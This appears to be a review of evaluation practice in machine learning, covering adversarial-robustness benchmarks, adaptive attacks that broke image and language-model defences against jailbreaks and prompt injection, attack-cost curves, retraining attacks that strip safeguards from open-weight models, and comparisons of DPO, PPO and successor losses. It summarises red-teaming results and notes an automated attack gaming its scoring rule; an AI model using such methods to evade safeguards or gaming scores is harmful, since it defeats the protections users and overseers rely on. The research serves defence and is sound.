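| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 17.87 → 19.82 | 26.09 → 27.73 | 8.22 → 7.91 |

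The two large leads barely shrank, while the three small ones shrank by 41 to 72 percent. On MNIST with the larger limit, IBP scored higher than SABR and STAPS, which had both beaten it in the published figures. The remaining lead of 0.15 points there could easily be chance, since the standard error for a test of 10,000 images is about 0.24 points at that accuracy.

Newer methods can also do better on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10 with the larger limit, MTL-IBP has almost no lead over IBP in certified accuracy, but it classifies 54.3 percent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 48.5 percent for IBP. A developer would still have good reason to choose MTL-IBP.

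The biggest change in ranking was on TinyImageNet, where CROWN-IBP, a 2020 refinement of IBP, rose from 17.9 to 22.1 percent and overtook SABR and TAPS. The published figures had put it more than two points behind both. Favouritism is unlikely to explain this, because TAPS was an earlier method of Mao's. MTL-IBP stayed well ahead of all three. Mao and colleagues changed the code and the tuning together, so the results don't show how much of each improvement came from tuning alone.

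### Where the recent gains come from

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen substantially since 2020. The main public ranking is RobustBench, which scores models under AutoAttack. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed its 98 CIFAR-10 entries for the standard limit of 8/255. The best, by Amini and colleagues, reaches 75.3 percent robust accuracy. It gets 93.6 percent of unaltered images right, compared with 99.5 percent for the best ordinary classifiers, so robustness still comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images. None of the entries is from after 2024, but this may be because teams have lost interest in the ranking rather than because progress has stopped.

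Most of the rise came from data and compute. In 2020, Pang and colleagues' best TRADES model reached 54.4 percent without extra data. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7 percent with the same objective. They trained a much deeper network on 500 million image samples, most of them synthetic, and used more than 10²¹ FLOPs. Smaller changes to the training recipe may explain some of the 19-point gain, but none of it came from a new objective. The current leader uses a network of the same depth and width as theirs and scores only 1.6 points more.

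Using the same compute differently also helped. The previous record holder had 267 million parameters and scored 70.7 percent. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same training compute to train a network of 79 million parameters on more images, and it reached 71.6 percent.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also reports large benefits from more training data and better synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that these benefits will run out at about 90 percent robust accuracy. They estimate that reaching human performance by scaling alone would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, a billion times what their best model used. People would not score 100 percent either, because some alterations within the limit make a picture of one thing look like another. In a test with three members of the research team, human accuracy averaged about 90 percent.

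Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, question how much of the improvement from synthetic data is real. They argue that when methods train on hundreds of millions of generated images, the training data may resemble the test images so closely that robustness scores are too high. They also note that RobustBench entries differ in architecture, training time and data all at once, so a higher rank does not show that a training method is better.

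Their own benchmark fixes all three. It covers more than twenty methods, most of which try to reduce the compute needed for adversarial training by replacing the ten-step search with a single step. On CIFAR-10, the original method scored 44.3 percent under AutoAttack, below most of the lower-compute methods. Pan and Yao also ran the original method with weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights during training and uses that as the final model. This added about 1 percent to the training time and raised the score to 50.5 percent, the highest of any method on CIFAR-10.

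A reader who saw only the lower score would conclude that the newer methods were more robust. Pan and Yao write that they applied weight averaging to every method, so comparing the version without it to the rest is unfair. The shared training recipe may also suit the original method badly. Pang and colleagues had reached 48.5 percent with the original method on the same type of network, without weight averaging but with a different learning-rate schedule.

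The newer methods are clearly faster to train. One of them, LIET, scored 50.0 percent on CIFAR-10 after 2,605 seconds of training, while the original method with weight averaging needed 7,027 seconds to score 50.5 percent. On TinyImageNet the two scored 19.9 and 19.8 percent, and LIET took 40 percent as long to train.

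## How does the strength of the attack change the verdict on a defence?

A robustness test measures how often the attempted attacks succeeded. A better attack may exist, so apart from scoring errors, a defence can be weaker than its score but never stronger. A team gives its new defence a large advantage by testing it with a weak attack and comparing it with a baseline that others have attacked hard for years.

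### Why a defence's score is an upper bound

A threat model states what an attacker knows and may do, such as changing each colour value in an image by at most 8. Let S be the set of all attacks that the threat model permits. Let c(a, x) be 1 if the model still behaves correctly when attack a targets input x, and 0 if it fails. The true robust accuracy is:

average over inputs x of [ min over a in S of c(a, x) ]

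Nobody can try every attack in S, so a test takes the minimum accuracy over a subset. The measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true one, because trying more attacks can lower the minimum but never raise it.

The formula takes the minimum separately for each input. Suppose two attacks each break 40 of 100 inputs, and 25 of those inputs are broken by both. Averaging the two results gives a robust accuracy of 60 percent. But together the attacks break 55 inputs, so the accuracy against someone who can use both is 45 percent.

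Upper bounds cannot rank two defences unless both are about equally tight. If one defence scores 80 percent and another 47, the 80 may be far above the first defence's true score while the 47 is close to the second's.

An attack can be weak because it makes too few attempts or because it does not suit the defence. An attack is adaptive if its designers knew how the defence worked and built the attack to defeat it. A static test instead uses the same fixed list of old attacks against every defence, including defences trained on similar lists.

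The bound also assumes that every success is real. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that an automated attack sometimes raised its score by exploiting the scoring rule without achieving its goal, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

### Image defences that failed a second test

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Attacks on image classifiers, such as PGD, usually follow the gradient, which measures how changing each colour value would change the loss. Seven of the nine defences removed the gradient, randomised it or made it useless. Attacks that relied on it stalled, even though alterations within the allowed limit could still fool the model. Using attacks designed to get around this problem, Athalye and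 colleagues defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

The table gives accuracy under attack for some of these defences, at the limits their own teams had chosen.

| Defence | Original test | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Image transformations, ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
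| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |

Under the stronger attack, adversarial training alone kept its reported robustness, with 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding thermometer encoding, which turns each colour value into a row of zeros and ones, had seemed to raise accuracy from about 50 percent to 80, but under the stronger attack the combination scored 30 percent, worse than adversarial training alone. The developers had trained the combination against their own weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a strong one.

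The original results already suggested that the attack used to test the defence was weak. Altered images made to fool a different model cut the combination's accuracy to 67 percent, while an attack with full access to the defended model left it at 80 percent. More access should never make an attacker less successful. Athalye and colleagues list other signs of a weak attack, such as a success rate that doesn't rise when the attacker may change more of the image, or that stays below 100 percent when there is no limit on the changes.

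Researchers responded by testing defences with adaptive attacks. The share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then re-tested 13 defences from leading conferences. They substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13, and most were no more robust than a baseline model. They had chosen the defences to cover a variety of ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field.

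More computing power was not the main reason these defences failed. The new attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers and used only known techniques. No single attack would have defeated all 13 defences, but many teams had reused an attack that had worked on some earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to their own.

Running one fixed attack on every defence favours the defence that the attack is least suited to, even though the comparison looks matched. A fairer test puts similar effort into designing an attack for each defence. Tramèr and colleagues also found that many new defences, when combined with adversarial training, were less robust than adversarial training alone, as with thermometer encoding.

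### Language-model defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues say that evaluations of language-model defences have repeated the early mistakes of research on image models. Many teams test only with fixed lists of old attacks or run a general-purpose attack with little computing power.

Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injections. A prompt injection is text that an attacker places in material the model will read, such as an email, to make the model act against its user. Some defences add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, some screen text with a separate classifier, and the rest run a hidden check whose result an injection should change.

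Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12, though not all:

- Two defences that add instructions to the prompt had let through as few as 1 percent of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for models that use tools. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time.
- MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, went from 2 percent to 96 percent on the same benchmark.
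- Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, failed on every request.
- PIGuard, a classifier, did best, with a success rate of 71 percent.

The attacker's knowledge matters as well as the number of attempts. An automated search succeeded against MELON, a defence that runs the model twice and compares its actions, 76 percent of the time without information about the defence and 95 percent of the time with full information.

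People found weaknesses that automated attacks missed. In a contest with $20,000 in prizes, more than 500 participants together defeated all 40 challenges. On a selected subset, the contestants as a group succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time. Testing with the search alone would therefore have overstated the protection. However, the two budgets were very unequal, because a challenge counted as broken if any one contestant broke it, so the result does not show that one skilled person beats a search.

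These success rates cannot be used to rank the 12 defences, because the benchmarks and attacks differed. The AgentDojo tests also used only 80 tasks, so PIGuard's figure has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Nasr and colleagues still see some use for classifiers, because they are easy to add and they stop unsophisticated attackers.

### Measuring how much an attack costs

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence would break, so they assumed an attacker with ample computing power and did not measure the resources needed to break it. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured those resources in "Risk Under Pressure". They argue that real attackers have limited budgets, so a defence can be useful if breaking it takes enough resources.

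They let an attack make up to ten attempts, or steps, on each harmful request and stop at its first success. For each number of steps k they calculate two values:

- R(k), the risk, is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within k steps.
- C(k) is the average compute per request up to step k, in trillions of FLOPs (TFLOPs).

Plotting R against C gives a risk-compute curve. The main summary number is the compute to 50 percent risk, the smallest C(k) at which R(k) is at least 0.5. If R(k) never reaches 0.5, this number is infinite.

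In this invented example, each step uses 5 TFLOPs. Step 2 adds only 4 TFLOPs to the average because the attack has already stopped on a fifth of the requests.

| Steps allowed | Risk | Average compute per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5.0 |
| 2 | 35% | 9.0 |
| 3 | 45% | 12.25 |
| 4 | 55% | 15.0 |

The compute to 50 percent risk is 15 TFLOPs. A report of the success rate after four steps would give only the 55 percent.

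Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten open models with up to 8 billion parameters, using three published attacks. JailBroken applies ready-made templates and needs little compute. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request after each failure. GCG uses the target model's gradients, which requires access to its weights and far more compute. The main benchmark was HarmBench, with 200 harmful requests, and they ran each test with ten random seeds.

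The compute an attack needed depended heavily on its type. Between the 0.5-billion and 7-billion versions of Qwen2.5, the compute needed to reach 50 percent risk rose 20-fold for GCG, from 20.0 to 399.7 TFLOPs, but only 2.8-fold for the templates, from 8.2 to 22.8. Much of the GCG increase comes from measuring attacks in FLOPs, because each step on a model 14 times larger takes about 14 times as much compute. The larger model was also harder to break, as GCG's success rate after ten steps fell from 99 to 73 percent, though the templates' success rate fell only from 99 to 94 percent.

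On the tenth model, Qwen3-8B, they tested only whether GCG attacks developed on a much smaller model would carry over. The attacks succeeded on 15 percent of requests, and their success rate levelled off after the first few steps.

### A model that looks safer under one attack and less safe under another

Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B that its developers trained further for safety with reinforcement learning. The table shows the attack success rate after ten steps, where lower is better, and the compute needed to reach 50 percent risk, in TFLOPs, where higher is better.

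| Attack | Success on Qwen3-4B | Success on SafeRL | Compute for Qwen3-4B | Compute for SafeRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| Templates | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| GCG | 36% | 67% | not reached | 189.0 |

A paper that used only PAIR would report that safety training had lowered the attack success rate by 23 percentage points, while one that used only GCG would report that it had nearly doubled the rate. The results were similar on a second benchmark, JailbreakBench, where PAIR's success rate fell from 96 to 74 percent and GCG's rose from 28 to 63 percent. Some requests appear in both benchmarks, so the second is not a fully independent check, but the differences are many times larger than the confidence intervals of about 2 points.

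Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the reversal to the training data. SafeRL learned from hostile requests in ordinary language, while GCG produces strings that look nothing like them. This would explain why the training failed to help against GCG, but not why the model became easier to break, and they ran no experiment to find out.

An attacker who can choose among the three would probably not use GCG on either model. The highest success rate of any single attack is 98 percent on the base model and 83 percent on SafeRL. Templates reach 50 percent risk with the least compute, 21.2 TFLOPs on the base model and 24.5 on SafeRL. The safety training helped by both measures, though the attacker needs only about 16 percent more compute. Combining attacks could raise both success rates, since different attacks may work on different requests.

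The benefit also varied with the type of harm. Under the templates, reaching 50 percent risk with SafeRL took about five times as much compute for harassment as for cybercrime. For cybercrime and illegal activities, attacks produced more risk per unit of compute against SafeRL than against the base model.

Even with a single attack, the verdict can depend on the budget. Under PAIR, the base model was more robust than SafeRL at low compute, and SafeRL overtook it only as the attack continued. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal between two attacks on one model, with the budget measured in calls to the model instead of FLOPs. At 5 calls, the first attack had a success rate of 60.5 percent and the second 43.5 percent, but at 100 calls the rates were 91.5 and 96.0 percent. Which attack is the harder test of a defence therefore depends on how many calls the evaluator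 allows.

### Later training that weakened a model

Developers usually release the last version of a model, but it is not always the hardest to attack. The developers of Tulu 3, an open model family, published a copy after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the base model to imitate example answers. DPO follows, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked all four copies of the 8-billion-parameter model:

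| Stage | GCG success | PAIR success | Template success | Compute to 50% risk, templates (TFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100% | 100% | 100% | 9.2 |
| SFT | 31% | 42% | 50% | 52.4 |
| DPO | 52% | 75% | 67% | 40.9 |
| RLVR | 54% | 79% | 90% | 25.7 |

The model was most robust after SFT and less robust to every attack after DPO. RLVR made little further difference against GCG or PAIR, but template attacks succeeded much more often after it. The pattern was similar on JailbreakBench.

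Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that DPO fitted too closely to preference data with few hostile requests, and that RLVR's rewards did little to reinforce refusals. These explanations are plausible but untested. The researchers also did not measure how useful each copy was, so the SFT version may have been safer partly because it was less capable or refused more often.

The SFT row also shows a weakness of the summary figure. Templates broke almost exactly half of the requests, so the compute to 50 percent risk is 52.4 TFLOPs. If they had broken a few fewer requests, the figure would have been infinite. A reader needs the whole curve, or at least the final success rate, to see how close such a case is to 50 percent.

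### How much protection does a higher cost give?

Athalye and colleagues reject limits on an attacker's computing power. They argue that if two defences are equally robust, one that takes ten seconds to break is no better than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues add that a defence a cluster of GPUs can break within a day should not count as secure in the way encryption does.

This does not rule out the approach of Ehghaghi and colleagues, since some attackers will give up if an attack needs enough compute. But the attacks in their study need far too little compute for that. A GCG run over all 200 HarmBench requests took 3 to 10 hours on a single GPU, or about one to three minutes per request. The two faster attacks took 9 to 18 seconds per request. The curves are therefore more useful for comparing models than as evidence that any of these models takes too much compute to attack.

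The scores are also upper bounds on robustness, because none of the three attacks was adapted to a particular defence and the budgets were small. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG normally runs for 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total. Ehghaghi and colleagues allowed 10 steps with 128 candidates each, or 1,280 in total, which is 0.5 percent of the usual number. The table's result that GCG did not reach 50 percent risk on Qwen3-4B applies only to that small budget.

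### Safeguards on models that anyone can retrain

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove its safeguards by training it further. Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive such training. To test one, an evaluator has to retrain the model as an attacker would, so the attack's strength depends partly on how much effort the evaluator puts into tuning it.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-tested two of these safeguards in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Representation Noising (RepNoise) aims to keep a model from answering harmful questions, and Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) aims to remove knowledge useful for making weapons. They tested the models that the original teams had released and used only the kinds of attack that those teams claimed their safeguards could resist.

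They measured TAR with multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. The model scored about 71 percent without the safeguard and about 25 percent with it, which is what guessing among four answers would give. In the original evaluation, two of the retraining attacks that Qi and colleagues later repeated left the score near 25 percent, and a third raised it to about 45 percent.

Qi and colleagues ran each of these three attacks five times with different random seeds. The originally reported scores were within the range they found, but the best run of every attack exceeded 60 percent. The original RepNoise code always presented the training data in the same order. With random orders and five runs, the most harmful result at two of the three learning rates was almost the same as for a model without the safeguard.

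Reporting the best of five runs would overstate how well an ordinary method performs, but it is appropriate for an attack, because the attacker needs only one of the five retrained models to regain the knowledge. Luck on the test questions cannot explain the result, since the test has 1,273 questions and a standard error of about 1.4 points at 60 percent.

Two other changes had a similar effect. When Qi and colleagues replaced the original teams' training code with a widely used public library, the attacks became more reliable against both safeguards. They also changed how the learning rate varied during training. One of the original attacks on TAR had sometimes failed, but with the new schedule it consistently recovered most of the knowledge.

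Both versions of that attack took about 8.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, with equal training steps and data, yet they would have led to different verdicts on the safeguard. Attacks with equal compute can therefore differ in strength, and an evaluator also has to report how many settings they tried.

Averaging results across attacks can also hide a failure. TAR's developers tested 28 retraining attacks and gave the average as their main result. They had found that two of the attacks, which used a form of retraining that takes little compute, largely defeated the safeguard. Suppose 26 attacks leave the score at 25 percent and two raise it to 65 percent. The average is then about 28 percent, close to guessing, but an attacker who uses either of those two gets 65 percent.

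The safeguards also seem to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. An early version of TAR scored about 25 percent on the biology questions in their standard format. Without retraining the model, Qi and colleagues raised the score to more than 45 percent by changing the format and reading the answers from the model's full response. For the later version, further training on data without the restricted knowledge largely restored the score.

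The later version no longer revealed answers when the format changed, but it often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense. It scored 4.8 percent on school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4 percent for the original model. General damage to the model may therefore explain part of its low score on hazardous questions.

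## Is DPO better than PPO, and are its successors better than DPO?

In comparisons on equal preference data, PPO has usually scored slightly higher than DPO but used much more compute. Few of the methods that followed DPO clearly outperform it once researchers tune them all. Some of the larger published differences come from poor settings for one of the methods.

### How RLHF uses PPO

RLHF has three stages:

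1. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on good answers produces a starting model. Developers keep a copy of it as the reference model, π_ref.
2. In reward modelling, a second model learns to give each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). For every pair in which people preferred y_w to y_l, training lowers the loss −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a probability that y_w wins.
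3. In reinforcement learning, the language model π writes its own answers and learns to raise the average of this quantity:

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Averaged over the model's answers, the second term is β times the KL divergence from the reference model, so a larger β penalizes moving away from that model more heavily. An answer ten times as likely as it was under the reference model gets a penalty of 2.3β, or 0.23 points of reward at β = 0.1.

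PPO carries out the third stage. Another network, the value model, predicts the score that an answer will get. The advantage is the actual score minus this prediction. PPO makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and it limits how much a single update can change the model. Training is slow because the model being trained has to keep writing new answers.

### How DPO avoids the reward model

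The third stage has a known mathematical solution. For a given reward r, the best possible model is:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for r gives β log [π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in 2023, put this expression into the reward model's loss. Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels:

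loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Developers can train the language model directly on this loss, without having it write new answers.

Suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. The two log ratios then differ by 1.39. At β = 1, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.22, so the pair needs little further change. At β = 0.1, it has fallen only to 0.63, and training keeps pushing the two probabilities apart. A low β therefore lets the model move further from the reference model, as it does in RLHF.

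### Three changes that rescued PPO

By early 2024 DPO led many academic benchmarks, although ChatGPT and Claude had been built with PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, examined whether better settings would improve PPO's standing. They started from an ordinary version with batches of 64 answers and added three changes in turn:

- Advantage normalization rescales the advantages in each batch to a common range.
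- Larger batches, of 512 answers by default, make each update less noisy.
- A moving reference model slowly follows the model in training, so the penalty no longer ties the model to its starting point.

The table shows results on a dialogue task, scored by a separate reward model, and on programming problems at three difficulty levels. The programming scores are the share of problems solved in at least one of five attempts. The last row is an iterated form of DPO, in which the model writes new answers, a reward model or a set of test cases labels them, and the model trains on the labeled answers with DPO.

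| Training | Dialogue | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| With advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| With a moving reference as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Iterated DPO | 0.678 | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |

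On programming, whether PPO beat iterated DPO depended on PPO's settings. Ordinary PPO made the model far worse than it was after SFT and lost to iterated DPO, but adding advantage normalization alone put PPO ahead. On dialogue, the changes hardly mattered because ordinary PPO already beat both iterated DPO and plain DPO, which scored 0.611.

Xu and colleagues put less work into DPO. They kept its learning rate fixed, searched over batch sizes and tried β at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 on two tasks, with little effect. On programming, they trained PPO for up to 16 passes through the data and kept the best checkpoint, but gave DPO a single pass because its performance was deteriorating. On CodeContest, a harder programming benchmark, the model solved 15.2 percent of problems before plain DPO and none after it, and its output contained many meaningless fragments. This may be a limit of DPO or a failed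 training run that other settings would have prevented.

The data also made a large difference to DPO. In a safety test, a model trained with DPO gave safe answers 55.4 percent of the time, compared with 99.5 percent with PPO. DPO reached 71.8 percent when Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on safe answers from the same dataset, and 95.8 percent when they also removed pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe. Iterated DPO reached 99.9 percent, but PPO's answers were still much more helpful by the benchmark's measure.

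Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect that DPO can produce bad models. Suppose the data contain one pair, which ranks answer A above answer B, and the reference model never writes a third answer, C. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the trained model gives B zero probability, even if it writes C 90 percent of the time. The KL penalty in RLHF would rule that out. The example proves that the DPO loss permits such a model, but not that training tends to produce one.

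### PPO and DPO on the same data

PPO had a smaller lead in a broader comparison. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model with each method on five preference datasets and averaged its scores over six categories of ability. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 examples because of limited computing resources. The last column shows their results for DPO on the full datasets.

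| Dataset | DPO, same data | PPO, same data | DPO, full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 57.8 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | not cut |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 58.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 59.2 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | not cut |

With equal data, PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. But on each of the three datasets that had been reduced in size, DPO trained on the full data scored higher than PPO trained on the smaller set. These differences are only 0.2 to 0.5 points, and PPO might also have improved with more data. Still, a developer with a fixed amount of compute might get better results by training on more examples with DPO than by using PPO.

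The average also combines very different results across abilities. PPO led by 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning, and trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points in safety came entirely from Chatbot Arena, whose data had made the model much less safe. PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3 on safety with that dataset. Their safety scores were within a point of each other on the other four datasets.

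*Tulu 3* (2024) also compared PPO with DPO on the same prompts and kept DPO for the preference stage of training. The variant it chose, which divides each answer's log ratio by the answer's length, did best overall in its tests. That choice may not carry over to other models, because in *SimPO* (2024) the same change improved DPO significantly in only one setting, where the training data strongly favoured long answers.

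### The successors of DPO

Researchers have proposed dozens of changes to the DPO loss. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in _A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO_, describe a common test in which a team tunes its new method but leaves the baseline at default settings. The extra tuning by itself gives the new method an advantage.

The new losses differ from DPO in how they score an answer. DPO uses the log ratio of the answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. SimPO drops the reference model, uses the average log-probability per token and sets a target margin, γ, between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. ORPO and ASFT use the odds of generating the answer, p/(1 − p).

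They also differ in how they use the scores. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO use a pairwise loss, which depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. ASFT, NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero use a pointwise loss, which separately pushes the preferred answer's score up and the other's down. If the preferred answer scores 3 and the other scores 1, the pairwise loss −log σ(3 − 1) is 0.13, and lowering both scores by 2 leaves it unchanged. The pointwise loss −log σ(3) − log σ(−1) is 1.36, and the same shift cuts it to 0.63, so minimizing a pointwise loss can favor changes that don't affect the ranking.

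### Eight methods after a search for each

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared these eight methods after tuning each one. They planned to try at least six values of β and four learning rates per method, with ranges of β suited to each loss. The main test was AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4's. The score is the model's win rate, corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers.

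ORPO and ASFT needed changes before they could be compared with the other methods, because both combine imitation of good answers and preference learning in one stage and neither has a β. On an 8-billion-parameter model, ORPO in its original form scored 14.8 percent, while DPO scored 23.4 percent. When Gorbatovski and colleagues gave ORPO a separate SFT stage first, as DPO has, its score rose to 24.1 percent. ASFT's score rose only from 14.5 to 16.4 percent.

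They then added a β to both methods, ASFT and ORPO. In the main experiments at 8 billion parameters, tuning β alone, with the learning rate fixed at its previous best, added 8.27 points to ASFT and 3.46 to ORPO. On a summarization task with a smaller model, it added 43.4 points to ASFT's win rate. Tuning one neglected setting can improve a method more than most papers report for a new idea.

These are the tuned results at 8 billion parameters. ArenaHard is a second benchmark with a judge model.

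| Method | Type of loss | Best β | AlpacaEval 2 | Mean of best three settings | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 0.003 | 26.8 | 26.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 0.001 | 28.2 | 27.1 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 1.0 | 27.7 | 27.0 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 0.5 | 28.3 | 25.7 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 0.003 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 17.3 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 0.0003 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 15.1 |
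| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 0.0003 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 0.1 | 20.8 | 20.3 | 13.5 |

None of DPO's successors has a convincing lead over it. ORPO is 1.4 points ahead on AlpacaEval 2, where each score has a standard error of about 0.8, but it falls behind DPO when the comparison uses the mean of the best three settings. SimPO's lead of 2.5 points on ArenaHard is the strongest evidence of an improvement, though the confidence intervals overlap. All four pointwise methods did worse than DPO.

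The best value of β for DPO was 0.003 here and between 0.005 and 0.05 in three other setups. Xu and colleagues tried no value below 0.05, so they may have underestimated DPO, although their tasks and models were different.

### Do pairwise losses really do better?

At 8 billion parameters, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one on both benchmarks. Of the 70 ways to split eight methods into two groups of four, this split gives the largest difference in favour of the first group, so p = 1/70, or 0.014, the lowest value this test can produce. The test assumes that the researchers chose the grouping before they saw the scores.

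Better evidence comes from pairs of losses that use the same score for each answer and differ only in whether they are pairwise or pointwise. In one such pair, ORPO, which is pairwise, beat ASFT, which is pointwise, by 7.4 points. Gorbatovski and colleagues built two more pairs from other scores and tested them with a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. The pairwise versions won by 2.4 and 0.9 points. The ranking of the two groups also held on Mistral 7B, a model from a different developer.

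Unequal tuning is unlikely to explain the result. At 8 billion parameters, SimPO was tuned with only one learning rate, for a total of seven combinations of settings, while DPO was tuned with 18 combinations. NCA, a pointwise method, was tuned with 36 and still performed worse than both.

The difference did not appear in every test. With a model of 3 billion parameters, all eight methods scored between 10.3 and 11.4 percent on AlpacaEval 2. On summarization, seven of the eight won more than 90 percent of comparisons. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity on shifting all the scores for a prompt up or down. A small model on a hard task would then do badly with either type of loss, while on an easy task a model would have enough capacity despite the waste. They saw this pattern in very small artificial networks, where the two types differed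 only at intermediate sizes, but the explanation remains a hypothesis for large language models.

Other studies that tuned both DPO and SimPO also found them close. Ahrabian and colleagues tried five values of β for DPO and 24 combinations of β and γ for SimPO, each with several learning rates and training lengths. With the best settings for each method, DPO's answers beat SimPO's 47.5 percent of the time and lost 51.1 percent. With settings at the 75th percentile of each search, DPO's answers won only 44.3 percent of the time. SimPO may suit a developer who can run only a small search, although these percentiles depend on which settings each search included.

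*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports a search over 32 combinations for SimPO on a different 8-billion-parameter model. SimPO averaged 62.4 over 11 benchmarks and DPO averaged 63.4, and both scored much higher than the starting model.

### Twenty variants with identical settings

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, built OXRL, a framework in which every method shares the same code, data, optimizer and training schedule, so that only the loss changes. In the largest experiment, Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems using DPO and 19 variants, with five random seeds for each method, for 100 runs in all. Li tested the resulting models on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 such problems.

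No variant was significantly better than DPO, which solved 49.8 percent of the problems. ORPO did best, with 53.9 percent. SimPO did worst, with 38.2 percent, and was the only variant that differed significantly from DPO. In a separate comparison at several model sizes, SimPO was again the worst of five methods that learn from fixed data when the model had 1.5 billion parameters, but it was the best of the five at 7 billion, with 85.8 percent against DPO's 83.9.

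Li compares this outcome with a similar result that Lucic and colleagues found for GANs. But Lucic and colleagues tried 100 settings for each variant, while Li tried one setting for each loss.

Li's paper describes these settings as each method's published defaults, but its list of settings gives SimPO a β of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5, with the same learning rate as DPO. A β of 0.1 comes from the original DPO work. For SimPO, Ahrabian and colleagues searched β values from 1.0 to 2.5, and *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* used values from 2 to 10, roughly following the ranges of SimPO's developers.

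### Why the same β is not the same setting

In DPO, β multiplies a sum over all the tokens in an answer, while in SimPO it multiplies an average per token. For an answer of 200 tokens, the sum is 200 times the average, so a β of 0.1 in DPO corresponds roughly to a β of 20 in SimPO. Using 0.1 for both methods therefore does not give them equivalent settings.

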